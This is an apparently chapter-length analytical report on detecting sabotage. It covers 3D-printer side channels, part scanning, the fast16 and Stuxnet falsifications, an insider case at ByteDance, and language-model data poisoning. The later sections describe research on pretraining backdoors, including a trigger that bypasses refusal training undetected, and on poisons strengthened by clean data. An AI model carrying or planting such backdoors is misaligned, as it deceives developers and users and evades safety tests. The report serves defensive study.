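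Recent studies of power use reach different conclusions about what the current can reveal. In *WattShield*, Ahsan and Ahmed (2025) put a single sensor on a printer's power supply. Their software separates the current for heating from the current for the motors, estimates how long each movement takes and checks that against the instructions, so it needs no trusted print for comparison. Of the nine attacks they tried on the printer's built-in software, five set off an alarm and four appeared only in logs that a person had to read. The sensor could not measure how much plastic the printer was depositing, and the shortest movement it detected was 1 mm. Ahsan and Ahmed set the temperature alarms using five prints of one object, too few to show how often a normal print would trigger them.

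By contrast, *Enhancing Power Side-Channel Detection of Attacks to Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, shows that power monitoring can detect changes in the flow of plastic, as well as voids that researchers had thought it would miss. The method measures the current to the motors and compares it with the expected pattern for the part being printed. It can detect finer changes than WattShield, but someone has to supply a trusted pattern.

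Hasan and colleagues trained a detector on the printer's own logs of temperatures, timing and communication between its components, using 98,720 samples from normal prints. They then tested it on normal samples and five kinds of sabotage. It caught 96.14% of the attack samples and raised false alarms on 5.01% of the normal ones. The researchers had set the threshold so that 5% of normal samples would exceed it, which partly determined the false alarm rate.

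These samples are short stretches of a print, not whole parts. If one stretch in a thousand came from an attack, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real, so a factory would have to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping a machine. The attacker in this experiment also controls the computer that the logs come from and could falsify them, whereas WattShield runs on a separate computer with no network connection. Hasan and colleagues add that some manufacturers' printers don't provide suitable logs, and that an attack that barely changes the readings may go unnoticed.

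### Scanning parts and breaking them

Scanning the finished part avoids the need to monitor the printer. In *XCheck*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) checked printed medical devices, such as bone screws and dental guides, with a hospital CT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. Their software compares the scan with the design to find extra or missing material, and checks whether the material absorbs X-rays as it should. Yu and colleagues proved that the comparison finds any change in shape larger than twice the scanner's resolution, if the scan is accurate.

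They tested 39 sabotaged devices and eight unsabotaged ones. The system found 37 of the 39, and the changes in the other two were well below the scanner's resolution. It also flagged two unsabotaged devices, which turned out to have channels blocked by faulty printing. A factory would want to reject those parts anyway, but it wouldn't know from the scan whether to look for an intruder or repair the printer.

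A conventional quality check, which measures the distribution of pore sizes, did worse on one of the same devices, a porous bone scaffold. When the researchers filled in part of the scaffold, the distribution hardly changed because the remaining pores were normal. Such checks are meant to catch the defects that manufacturing tends to cause, but an attacker can introduce different ones. The devices in the study were made of resin, which X-rays penetrate much more easily than thick metal.

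Destructive testing doesn't require a trusted design file. Engineers load a part until it breaks and compare its strength with the value they calculated or measured earlier. This can reveal a weakness from any source, including a change made to the design before the designer signed it. If the strength of normal test pieces has a standard deviation of 5%, four pieces that are 14% weaker, like those in the Virginia Tech dissertation, would have an average strength 5.6 standard errors below normal. That difference is far too large to attribute to chance.

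The number of parts a factory has to break to detect sabotage depends on the attack. Belikovetsky and colleagues distinguish static changes, such as an altered design file that weakens every copy, from dynamic ones, in which compromised software alters a part only under certain conditions. Breaking one part can expose a static change. If the attacker weakens 5% of the parts at random, the factory has to break 59 to have a 95% chance of including a weak one.

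The load also has to resemble actual use. A part that will fail from fatigue may survive a single steady pull. Five minutes on the taped-down drone would probably have exposed the sabotaged propeller. Manufacturers often print small test bars beside the real part and break those instead. The bars can reveal poor material or the wrong printing temperature, but not a weakness in the part's design.

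### How far the result applies to aircraft parts

Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks are possible on industrial printers that make metal parts for safety-critical systems, but their experiment did not test this. They chose the victim, the product and the flight. The victim did not update software promptly and did not measure or test the propeller. They flew only one drone with a sabotaged propeller, in rapid climbs that put a heavy load on the propeller, so the experiment does not establish a failure rate.

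A certified aerospace part must pass more checks. Belikovetsky and colleagues note that makers of functional parts usually finish with a non-destructive test, such as an ultrasonic scan for internal flaws. Metal parts also commonly go through a hot press that can close small gaps inside them. Yampolskiy told Dark Reading that professional printers are seldom connected directly to the internet, though an attacker may reach them through other computers.

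The attack is also harder when the part has to fail later. The researchers needed a propeller that would last a minute or two, and each trial took minutes. To make an aircraft part that passes every test and breaks after a thousand flights, an attacker using the same method would have to put trial parts through a thousand flights' worth of load.

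## False numbers shown to engineers: fast16 and Stuxnet

Engineers who test a part by breaking it need to know how strong it should be, and they often get that figure from a computer simulation. Plant operators use control-room screens to check that machines are working normally. Saboteurs have falsified both sets of numbers. Fast16 altered the results of engineering simulations, and Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the screens showed normal readings. Unlike the sabotaged propeller, which was a researchers' experiment, these two programs almost certainly came from governments.

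### How fast16 changed a calculation

The developers of fast16 built its main parts in July and August 2005. Its name became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked files stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers, which are programs that run deep inside the operating system, that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found a copy in 2019 but could not work out for years what it did. With the help of AI, he and Vitaly Kamluk explained it in April 2026, in SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026).

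When someone opened a program, fast16 checked whether the program was one of its targets. If so, it changed the program's instructions in the computer's memory but left the file on the disk unchanged. An engineer who moved the disk to a clean computer and compared the file's digital fingerprint with the manufacturer's would have found that they matched.

Fast16 targeted only a few programs, which it recognised by 101 rules. When SentinelOne ran these rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions, PKPM, which analyses buildings, and MOHID, which models the flow of water. A month later, Symantec's report *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program. Symantec's analysts also found separate sets of rules for up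 to ten versions of the software.

Even in these programs, fast16 acted only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only after they had reached a certain stage. An engineer who tested LS-DYNA on a car crash or a small practice problem would have got the right answer. This selectivity resembles a backdoor in a machine learning model, with the type of simulation as the trigger.

SentinelOne described the errors as small but systematic, though Symantec's analysis shows they could also be large. Some of the tampering lowered the true value gradually during the simulation, so a graph of the results had no sudden jump. But the reduction could become severe, and one routine cut results to a tenth of their true value. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction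 of 1–5% unusual.

A modest error can matter if it always goes in the same direction. Suppose the caliper maker simulates hard braking, and tampered software reports stresses 10% below the true ones. By the fatigue formula used for printed parts, with *m* equal to 5, the real life of the caliper is 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the calculated life. A caliper designed for 10,000 hours would last about 5,900. If the errors were random, the engineer would get a different stress each time and become suspicious, but a consistent error gives the same wrong stress every time. (Fast16 itself would have left a braking simulation alone.)

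### Checking the result on a separate computer

SentinelOne points out that verifying the calculations on a separate system would defeat this kind of sabotage, but that system would have to be uninfected. Fast16 copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network, so an engineer who doubted a result and reran the calculation on a nearby computer would probably have got the same false result and then trusted it more.

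Fast16 normally didn't install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products, so such a computer could have stayed clean and given the correct answer. An engineer who gets different answers from two computers running the same software should find out why before choosing which answer to use.

The table shows how much a second result is worth, depending on where it comes from.

| Source of the second result | What it shares with the first | Would it expose fast16? |
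|---|---|---|
| The same computer | Everything | No |
| Another computer on the network | The network, and probably the infection | Only if that computer is clean |
| An isolated computer with a fresh copy of the same program | The input data and the program's own faults | Yes |
| An isolated computer with a different program | The input data | Yes, if the error is larger than the usual difference between the programs |
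| A physical test | The design, but no software | Yes, if the error is larger than the uncertainty of the test |

Checking a result with a different program is more independent but less precise than checking it with a clean copy of the same program. Suppose two clean copies agree to within 0.1%, while two different programs usually differ by up to 5%. A 3% falsification would then be detectable only by comparison with a clean copy. But two copies of the same program share its unintentional errors, and if someone tampered with the program before the manufacturer shipped it, both copies will be wrong in the same way.

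The engineer also has to repeat the real job in full, because fast16 left small test problems unaltered. Repeating a simulation can take days, but the company doesn't have to repeat every job. Fast16 altered results whenever its conditions applied, so one untampered recalculation of an affected job would have exposed it.

An isolated computer can still be infected if the same administrator installs its software from the company's server, or if engineers carry programs to it on a USB stick. Only the input data should be transferred to it, and that data should come from the original drawings and measurements, because an attacker could also alter the input file. A customer or an outside laboratory with its own copy of the software can also do the recalculation.

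Some false numbers can be spotted without a second computer. Symantec notes that fast16 changed individual output values, which could then contradict other values that depend on them. An expert might have noticed the contradictions.

### Who made fast16, and did it work?

The evidence about who wrote fast16 is circumstantial. The NSA's file indicates that the agency knew of the program and told its operators not to worry about it, which suggests that the NSA or an ally made it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. SentinelOne also found weaker evidence in traces of old version-tracking tools, which programmers in high-security government work often used.

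The target is also uncertain. Symantec concludes from the type of simulation that fast16 targeted nuclear weapons research. Albright believes the target was Iran, because of the timing and the focus of the code, but cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026) also calls Iran only the likely target.

The published analyses also do not include a falsified result from a real victim. Symantec reproduced the falsification in its own tests, so the malware could work as intended. The best evidence that it did so in practice is the order in which its developers added support for different versions of the targeted program. In one case, they added an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that users had seen strange results, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one. But two teams at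 the same site may have used different versions, and Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal.

Researchers also disagree about the intended harm. SentinelOne suggested that false results could wear out equipment or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright doubts that a bad calculation would have reached a real device, and thinks the aim was to make successful simulations look like failures, so that engineers would waste months correcting a sound design. A company could suffer the same loss if someone falsified its simulations to make a good product look weak. It would ship nothing defective, but it might abandon the product or add unnecessary, expensive material.

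### Stuxnet's two attacks

Stuxnet, by contrast, showed its victims normal figures while their machines were wearing out. It attacked the plant at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges arranged in groups of 164. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) distinguishes two attacks that popular accounts often confuse.

The earlier attack closed valves, which raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges and stressed their rotors. Stuxnet first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack to the plant's own control program, which passed them on to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms. According to Symantec, it also blocked operators' attempts to change the valves. The attackers limited the damage deliberately. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013)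 explains that Stuxnet closed valves in only six of the 18 groups in a section of the plant, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges. It set them to run about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes. About a month later, it set them to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again, which took 50 minutes. The attack suspended the control program, which normally updates the speed readings in the controller's memory, so the screens would have kept showing the last values from before the attack, even though it did not replay any readings. Because centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, an unchanging reading would have looked normal.

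Genuine readings contain small random variations, so a simple program could look for the exact repetition of a replayed 21-second loop, which recurs about 171 times an hour. A frozen speed reading is harder to recognise as false because the true speed should hardly change either.

In both cases, a sensor that doesn't send its readings through the infected controller could show what was really happening. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the later attack if they had taken off their ear protection, since at least 164 centrifuges slowed down and sped up together. A microphone or vibration sensor with its own recorder could also detect these changes, as with the sound recordings of 3D printers. It would have to record all the time, because the speed attack ran for only about 65 minutes in every 54 days, less than 0.1% of the time. An engineer who took a separate reading once a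 day would almost certainly have missed it.

### How many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed

The usual estimate of the damage comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which used quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak.

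Iran's centrifuges broke often even without sabotage. Officials close to the agency put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. At 10%, about 220 of 8,692 centrifuges would break in three months. If the 1,000 broke within three months, that was more than four times the normal rate.

The code fits this explanation, because after slowing the motors, Stuxnet returned them to almost exactly the design speed of Iran's centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the brands of motor controller that Stuxnet attacked, and a batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together, so they treated Stuxnet only as a possible cause. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic energy organisation said that staff had prevented any harm. Production of enriched uranium rose during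 those months, though it stayed well below the centrifuges' design capacity.

So 1,000 centrifuges is better read as an upper estimate of what Stuxnet destroyed at that time. Langner argues that the attackers never wanted to destroy the whole plant at once. Iran kept spare centrifuges equal to at least half of those in use, so it could have replaced the destroyed ones. Its engineers would also have looked harder for the cause. Slow damage was easy to mistake for the plant's usual problems. A factory with a high scrap rate is vulnerable in the same way, because a few extra bad parts a day don't stand out.

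### How long each program stayed hidden

Stuxnet was discovered through its spread rather than its false readings. The later version could copy itself between computers, and Langner believes contractors' laptops carried it out of Natanz and eventually around the world. It infected roughly 100,000 computers. Zero Day reports that some began to crash, and in June 2010 the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda identified Stuxnet. The software also used stolen digital certificates and several previously unknown flaws in Windows, which made it conspicuous to anyone who looked closely.

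The earlier version spread less and attracted much less attention. Someone submitted a copy to VirusTotal, the virus-sharing service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. A copy of fast16 was also on VirusTotal for years, and in 2026 only one of the service's scanners flagged it.

| | fast16 | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Early preparation | Compiled July–August 2005 | Internet addresses registered November 2005 |
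| First known use against a victim | Unknown | Autumn 2007 |
| Copy sent to VirusTotal | 2016 or October 2017 (accounts differ) | 2007 |
| Identified as sabotage software | April 2026 | 2010 |
| Known physical damage | None | Possibly about 1,000 centrifuges |

Stuxnet therefore went undetected for somewhat less than three years. More than 20 years passed between fast16's compilation and its explanation, but its undetected period, measured from the first falsified decision to discovery, is unknown. Nobody has established when it first falsified a result or whether a victim ever found it. It probably stopped working long before 2026, because its driver does not run on Windows 7 or later.

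The most concrete objection from the Chinese security company Antiy also concerns the dates. The title of SentinelOne's report places fast16 five years before Stuxnet. In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, Antiy argues that this compares the year fast16 was compiled with the year Stuxnet was discovered. Stuxnet was already in preparation in 2005, so the real gap is much smaller. Antiy is right about this, and Zero Day independently describes the two programs as contemporaries.

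Antiy also accuses SentinelOne of trying to intimidate Iran by publishing in April 2026, during a crisis between the United States and Iran. It cites SentinelOne's government contracts and its staff's links to government bodies, but offers no direct evidence of why the company chose that date. The accusation doesn't affect SentinelOne's technical findings, which Antiy praises. Antiy also holds the United States responsible for fast16. The two companies have criticised each other before, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's motives.

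Antiy described errors in the fifth or sixth significant digit that might weaken bridges and dams years later. Symantec's analysis, published the following month, superseded that description. It found that the changes were much larger and affected only simulations of explosives.

### Could a commercial rival do the same?

Most companies have more reason to worry about competitors and employees than about foreign intelligence services. Langner thinks building Stuxnet took the resources of a state, mainly to gather intelligence, infiltrate the target and test the attack. The developers must have needed a group of working centrifuges filled with uranium gas, because empty ones would have reacted differently. But Langner argues that others can reuse the methods without such resources if they pick easier targets and accept that an attack may fail. Many plants use the same few brands of controller,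 and contractors with weak security often have direct access to the machines.

Code for this kind of sabotage is no longer scarce, and the technical skill is becoming easier to obtain. Amir (2026) reports in *How the mighty have fallen* that someone has posted a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code online, apparently made with the help of AI. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven AI models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. The models did better the more computing they could use, with no sign of levelling off. SentinelOne turned its fast16 investigation into an eight-stage test for AI models, and its *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of six model families completed it, though with real errors. The test measures how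 well a model can explain existing sabotage software, not how well it can design a falsification that engineers will believe.

A rival in the same industry already has some of the knowledge that Stuxnet's makers had to collect. A brake maker can buy the simulation software its competitor uses, and it knows which results decide whether a design goes ahead. It can test the effect of falsified results on its own products, without building a secret copy of a uranium plant. It would still need access to the competitor's computers, possibly for years, because fast16's developers had to support up to ten versions of the software.

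A rival company also has a weaker motive than a state. A state that wants to delay a weapons programme gains from every wasted month. A company that spoils a competitor's caliper may only send the customer to a third supplier, and it risks prosecution and large damages if investigators trace the software. Stealing the design would bring a more certain benefit. Fast16 and Stuxnet are therefore good evidence that engineers can work with false numbers for a long time, but they give little indication of how often companies will do this to each other.

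A rival with help inside a competitor's engineering department wouldn't need such software, because whoever writes the simulation report can change the stress figure by hand.

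## Tampering with language-model training: an insider and poisoned documents

An employee who can falsify a report may also be able to interfere with the training of the company's own models. Outsiders can interfere by publishing web pages, because many companies now use *large language models*, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. A lawsuit in Beijing concerns an insider, while the evidence on text from outsiders comes mostly from experiments.

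### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and then sued the intern. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources and tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July. ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) calls it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much.

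Rumours had put the damage far higher, with social media posts alleging losses of up to $10 million (Fortune, 2024). Others claimed the sabotage had affected 8,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. It said the intern had disrupted a research task in its commercial technology team, but not its official commercial projects, online business or main language models. The company did not disclose its actual loss, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service.

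The court of first instance awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, one-sixteenth of its claim, as Yang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews. The court also ordered the intern to forfeit all internship pay, and treated the matter as a breach of contract, not a crime. ByteDance's appeal was still under way in October 2026, according to the news site ifeng (2026).

That month the intern gave a different account in a podcast. Yang reports that the intern admitted using a program to stop or stall a fellow intern's training jobs about five times in roughly ten days. The intern reportedly did so because the colleague had been shutting down other people's jobs and managers had not stepped in. The intern apologised to the company but denied poisoning anything.

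Former colleagues responded with a long report alleging that the sabotage had lasted from March to 30 July 2024 and affected several projects. The business site Huxiu (2026) notes that this is one side's account, to which the intern had not publicly replied. Ifeng checked the public profiles of three people who had signed the report and found that two were lead authors of one of the affected projects. This makes it likely that the report comes from people who were involved, but doesn't confirm their account.

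The tampering therefore went undetected for about ten days by the intern's account and more than four months by the colleagues'. In both accounts, the main harm was lost training time, so this was mostly an availability attack. The press reports do not describe a tampered model reaching customers.

Destroying data is easier to recognise than tampering with training, because a team whose training run fails may spend weeks looking for a mistake in its own code. National Business Daily (2026) reports that a Beijing court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for deleting a company's AI data, in the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

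### Why sabotage can look like a bug

Training a large model is unreliable even without sabotage. Hundreds or thousands of processors may work on one job for weeks, and a fault in one of them can stop the rest. Engineers watch the *loss*, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The loss normally falls unevenly and sometimes jumps, so neither a jump in the loss nor a crashed job is strong evidence of tampering.

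Suppose a cluster of processors crashes four times a week on average, and a saboteur causes one more crash a week. Over 16 weeks, engineers would expect 64 crashes without sabotage, but chance alone could easily change that total by up to 16. The saboteur's extra crashes would therefore take almost four months to begin to stand out.

Sabotage that lets a job finish but makes the model slightly worse can be even harder to find. In research, nobody knows in advance how good a new model should be, so the team may conclude that its idea was poor. If the accuracy of identical runs has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the sabotage lowers accuracy by one point, the team needs about eight normal runs and eight sabotaged ones to see the difference clearly. Few teams can afford 16 runs of a large model, and they would have to suspect the right cause before making the comparison.

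Engineers usually investigate a bug by repeating the job, but this works badly if the fault comes and goes. If sabotage affects one run in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten repeats will all succeed. The former colleagues, whose claims appear in a second ifeng article (2026), say that the same code at ByteDance sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and that staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle looked for the cause until 30 July. They also allege that the intern's scripts replaced files in the shared training software and restored their original dates, so that the failures looked random.

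A file's date is poor evidence because anyone with enough access can change it. A digital fingerprint calculated from the file's contents would have revealed a replaced file whatever its date. The colleagues say one project recovered when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of a language model it relied on, and that the team later found someone had altered the copy in a shared folder. The fresh copy helped because it came from outside the place where the tampering had happened, and a clean computer would have exposed fast16 for the same reason.

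### What 250 documents did

Outsiders can't edit a company's training software, but they may be able to plant text that a model will learn from. A developer first *pretrains* a language model on general text, teaching it to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The developer or a customer then *fine-tunes* it on a smaller set of chosen examples so it follows instructions or does a particular job.

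Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining text. To control even 0.1% of the text for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to write 260 million tokens of poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

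The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

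The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

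With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the table shows their share of the training text.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
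| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The largest model therefore learned the backdoor from a share about 22 times smaller than the smallest model did.

The behaviour itself was almost harmless, because a user who received gibberish would see at once that something was wrong and would not act on it. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training to bring it out. At worst, such a backdoor could stop a customer-service chatbot from answering any message that mentions a certain product. Summaries of the threat often make broader claims. Anand (2026), for example, warns in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that it takes "fewer than 300 poisoned files to mislead a LLM". Making a model give false answers that people believe is a different task, and the gibberish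 experiment provides little evidence of how many documents it would need.

### Why the number stayed nearly constant

The attack worked about equally well on larger models trained on 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the extra clean text because they learn from fewer examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked about equally well when the researchers kept the model's size the same and changed only the amount of clean text.

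A second likely reason is that the clean text contains almost no counterexamples to the poison. In the steel example, 600 false labels on critical cracks competed with 400 correct labels on similar cracks, so the outcome depended on the share of false labels in that class. But if a rare trigger phrase occurs only in the 250 poisoned documents, gibberish follows it every time, and another billion tokens of ordinary text add no counterexamples.

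The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the share, the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples the model saw. The examples were less effective when many were packed into each training step, which suggests that the number of training steps that include them matters too.

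The result also held in fine-tuning, where the behaviour was more serious. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the trigger worked. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected the problem.

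### From a training archive to a finished product

Getting a few hundred documents into a public collection of training text is feasible. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for articles from Pravda, a pro-Russian propaganda network, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. It found about 40,000 English-language items by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects them to influence future models, but the count does not show an effect. Developers usually filter such archives and remove duplicates before training, so an article in the archive may never reach a model.

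A backdoor also has to survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Souly and colleagues did not test this, though they found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful backdoor in models of up to 4 billion parameters. It survived later training on clean data, more often in the larger models. But in their main experiments they poisoned 0.1% of the text, more than 200 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents. In one run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of the test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

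By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning but stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This backdoor came from fine-tuning and the model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result does not contradict that of Hu and colleagues. A company can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor, or that 250 documents are enough to plant a dangerous one in a finished product.

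### False facts without a trigger

A false medical answer can do more harm than gibberish because it looks true. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 that planting medical misinformation in training text can make a language model more likely to repeat medical errors. This kind of poisoning needs no trigger, since an ordinary question can produce the false answer.

Someone with access to the finished model can plant false facts without touching the training text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's parameters to insert false biomedical facts. They tested 1,025 such facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that compared only general test scores would have no reason to reject the altered model.

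The same weakness matters in a factory. Suppose the caliper maker's technicians use a language model to look up the torque for a mounting bolt, and a poisoned model gives 25 newton metres instead of the correct 35. If the company tests the model on 1,000 general engineering questions, this error lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points if the test includes that question, and otherwise has no effect. The company could test the model better by requesting every safety-critical value and comparing the answers with the signed drawings. As with seeded reference parts, the company knows the correct answers from another source.

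Altered models are also cheap to make. TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, reports that a security researcher poisoned an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and modify) in an hour for less than $100. The researcher still had to get somebody to use it. Companies can avoid altered copies by downloading a model from its original developer and checking its digital fingerprint, but this doesn't protect them from poison already in the developer's training data.

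### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a public campaign that began in January 2026, seeks to poison language models as a protest. It asks website owners to hide links to corrupted text where the programs that collect training data will find them. Futurism, relaying a report in The Register, describes the text as computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. Their stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity.

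The published reports give no measured effect on any model. Futurism says it is unclear how many site owners will join and whether AI companies can easily filter out the text. To show an effect, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the corrupted code and one without, and compare the programs they write.

SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the campaign drew on research into poisoning with small amounts of data. But the 250-document result is weak support for the campaign, because that attack linked one behaviour to a rare phrase, while Poison Fountain is untargeted and is meant to make models worse at programming in general. Training data also contains a vast amount of working code for the same tasks, so the proportion that comes from Poison Fountain probably matters a great deal.

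Planted web pages can also mislead AI products that search the web while answering. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a web page of invented claims about hot-dog eating, which leading chatbots repeated within 24 hours. A new model takes far longer than a day to train, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked up the page while answering. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A company can correct this kind of error without retraining the model by removing the page from the sources its chatbot searches.

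### When clean data strengthens a poison

A company that doubts a batch of training data may train a small model on that batch alone to see whether anything goes wrong. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can miss poisons that take effect only after the company adds clean data.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user named Michael. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German for 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

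Part of the surprise is that number lists can carry a habit from one model to another at all. An earlier study, whose first author also worked on this one, had shown that they can if both models start from the same parameters. But Clarke and colleagues also found the strengthening effect in an ordinary image classifier, which is closer to the models used in factory inspection.

Researchers trained a classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a small white patch and the false label "7", and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When tested on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, it classified only 9.8% as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the increase did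 not come just from having more data.

The first training set could be explained in two ways, either that the digits 0 to 4 count as 7 or that the patch means 7, so the classifier could fit the labels without relying on the patch. The clean pictures of 0 to 4 ruled out the first explanation. The classifier then learned the second and applied it to other digits too, which the attacker had never poisoned. The poison did harm even without the clean pictures, because the classifier almost always called a patched 0 to 4 a 7 in both cases.

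Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

strength = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical apart from the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone have a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the strength to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

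With an unlimited supply of matching clean data, the last term disappears and the strength depends only on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents were always surrounded by billions of tokens of ordinary text. The formula leaves out much of how training works, so it is only a rough guide. In the experiments, for instance, a very small share of poison did lose its effect as the researchers added still more clean data.

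Apart from the image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and data that the researchers constructed. They did not show that an outsider could use the effect against a company's production model. But the result undermines the practice of approving each supplier's data separately. A steel mill could receive pictures that seem harmless when tested alone but create a backdoor when mixed with its own. The mill should test the model it trains on the complete mixture.

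Clarke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, removing features that identify where examples came from before combining them. For the mill, that might mean cropping out a contractor's camera markings, which could otherwise act as a trigger. Screening the examples one by one also has limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass an automated safety check and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves against its developers' intentions.

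### What a company using a model can do about it

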